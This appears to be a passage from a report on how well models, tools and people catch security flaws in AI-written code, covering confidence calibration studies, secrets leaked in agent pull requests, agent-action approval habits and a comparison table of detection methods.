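The closest evidence on self-review for security is the ETH Zurich experiment, in which agents identified the flaw in their own code in about 70% of reviews. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues found the reviewer about equally useful on Codex's code and on people's code, but with less reasoning time, it lost more of its recall on Codex's code than on people's.

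### How much a model's confidence reveals

If a model could reliably estimate whether its code was secure, people could review only the code it rated as likely to be insecure. Siddiq and colleagues tested this with three older models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. After each model wrote code, they asked it for the probability that the code was secure, then ran the tests.

A model is well calibrated if the code it calls 80% likely to be secure turns out to be secure 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated

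calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*s*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number, *s*ᵢ the share of the group that was secure and *c*ᵢ its average confidence. A perfect score is 0. On 100 short Python tasks, the average error was 0.16 to 0.41, depending on the model. On 125 tasks that required repairing a known vulnerability in a real project, it was 0.70 to 0.73.

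Siddiq and colleagues also measured false trust, which they define as the share of all answers that were insecure even though the model reported at least 80% confidence. It was 9–17% on the short tasks and 70–83% on the project tasks. On the project tasks, the models reported that much confidence in at least 79% of their insecure patches. GPT-4o-mini did so for nearly all of its insecure patches, so a reviewer who read only its lower-confidence patches would have missed almost all the insecure ones.

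These figures exaggerate how badly the models judged security itself. The researchers asked the models to estimate the chance that the code was secure, assuming it worked, but counted any code that didn't work as insecure. Patches that failed to build account for 45–82% of the rise in calibration error between the two sets of tasks. Among the patches that did build, the calibration error was still about 0.5.

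On this evidence, a statement such as "I am 95% sure this is secure" is no reason to skip a test or a review, though newer models may judge their code better, particularly inside a harness that lets them run it. When the researchers had each model revise the short programs it was least sure about, at most 2.4% became secure, and two of the three models broke more than two-thirds of the programs that had worked.

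### What human reviewers catch

The best figures on review of agents' pull requests come from Sakib and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio, who flagged at least one "security smell" (a pattern that suggests risk) in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests. Most of the smells were mild, and 82.3% concerned the supply chain, typically installing a component without specifying its exact version.

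Nearly all the critical smells were secrets, such as passwords and access keys, written directly into the code. Language models labelled 272 strings as secrets, and the researchers judged 74 of them genuine. People added 50 of the 74 (67.6%), and agents added the other 24. Scanning only agents' commits for secrets would therefore miss most of the leaks in these projects.

For 60 of the 74 secrets (81.1%), no person or automated tool raised a warning before the change went in. A chart in the study labels these 60 "silently removed", so in some cases somebody may have noticed the secret and deleted it without comment. In the same chart, all 14 warnings came from automated tools, four from secret or code scanners and ten from AI tools such as Qodo and Copilot, so it appears that no human reviewer left a warning about any of the 74 secrets.

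Plain-text secrets are among the easiest flaws to recognise, so people probably miss subtler ones at least as often. But the study covers public projects, some of which may have had little human review.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the respondents who said they carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often let some kind of action through, such as running a command, without a close look. An action can expose a secret or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so a careful code review may not reveal it. The paper also cites earlier work in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes accepted passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

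The size of the changes makes this worse. Liu, Guan and colleagues collected 43 tasks from mature projects at the Chinese company Alibaba. The median change that developers had accepted for these tasks was 1,465 lines across 15 files. The researchers used an automated process to draw 750 specific acceptance criteria from the requirements and the accepted changes, and had experts check them. They also compared model judges with human annotators on the same patches, but didn't measure how well people review changes of this size.

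A plain model judge agreed with the annotators on 77.6% of the criteria. Giving it more detailed versions of the criteria didn't help (76.0%), and neither did letting it search the project by itself (78.0%). Agreement reached 95.2% when software first collected the relevant code for each criterion, the model judged each condition separately, and a fixed rule combined the answers. The criteria mostly describe business features, so the result may not carry over to security. It does suggest that people could approve a list of what the code must do and have a model check a long change against it.

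### Which methods have found which faults

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The LSCBench percentages are shares of working code that failed a security test, so they don't measure how many flaws the tests missed. The counts for secrets aren't detection rates for any one tool, since few projects use all of the tools.

| Fault | Type checkers, linters and scanners | Tests that run the code | Review by models | Review by people |
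|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Semgrep reported 17 cases in agents' pull requests | LSCBench: 76% of working code failed | No separate measurement | No measurement |
| Insecure deserialisation | A rule against pickle flagged 12 programs | LSCBench: 80% of working code failed | No separate measurement | No measurement |
| Over-permissive CORS | A text search found wildcards in 13 of 41 samples | No measurement | No measurement | No measurement |
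| Missing permission check | Bandit and Semgrep reported none in 1,355 files | LSCBench: 80% of working code with access-control tasks failed | CodeRabbit named 3 of 14 flaws where a check or similar safeguard was missing | No measurement |
| Secret in the code | Scanners reported 4 of 74 | No measurement | AI tools reported 10 of 74 | No recorded warnings for 74 |
| Silent type error | A compiler reported 633 type errors in two systems | No measurement | One published example, in TrueNAS | No measurement |
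| Broken convention | Nine free tools found 8 of 31 planted defects | SWE-Gate: 34% of working repairs broke a stated rule | SWE-Shield: model verdicts matched experts' 81% of the time | Reviewers request such fixes, but no detection rate |
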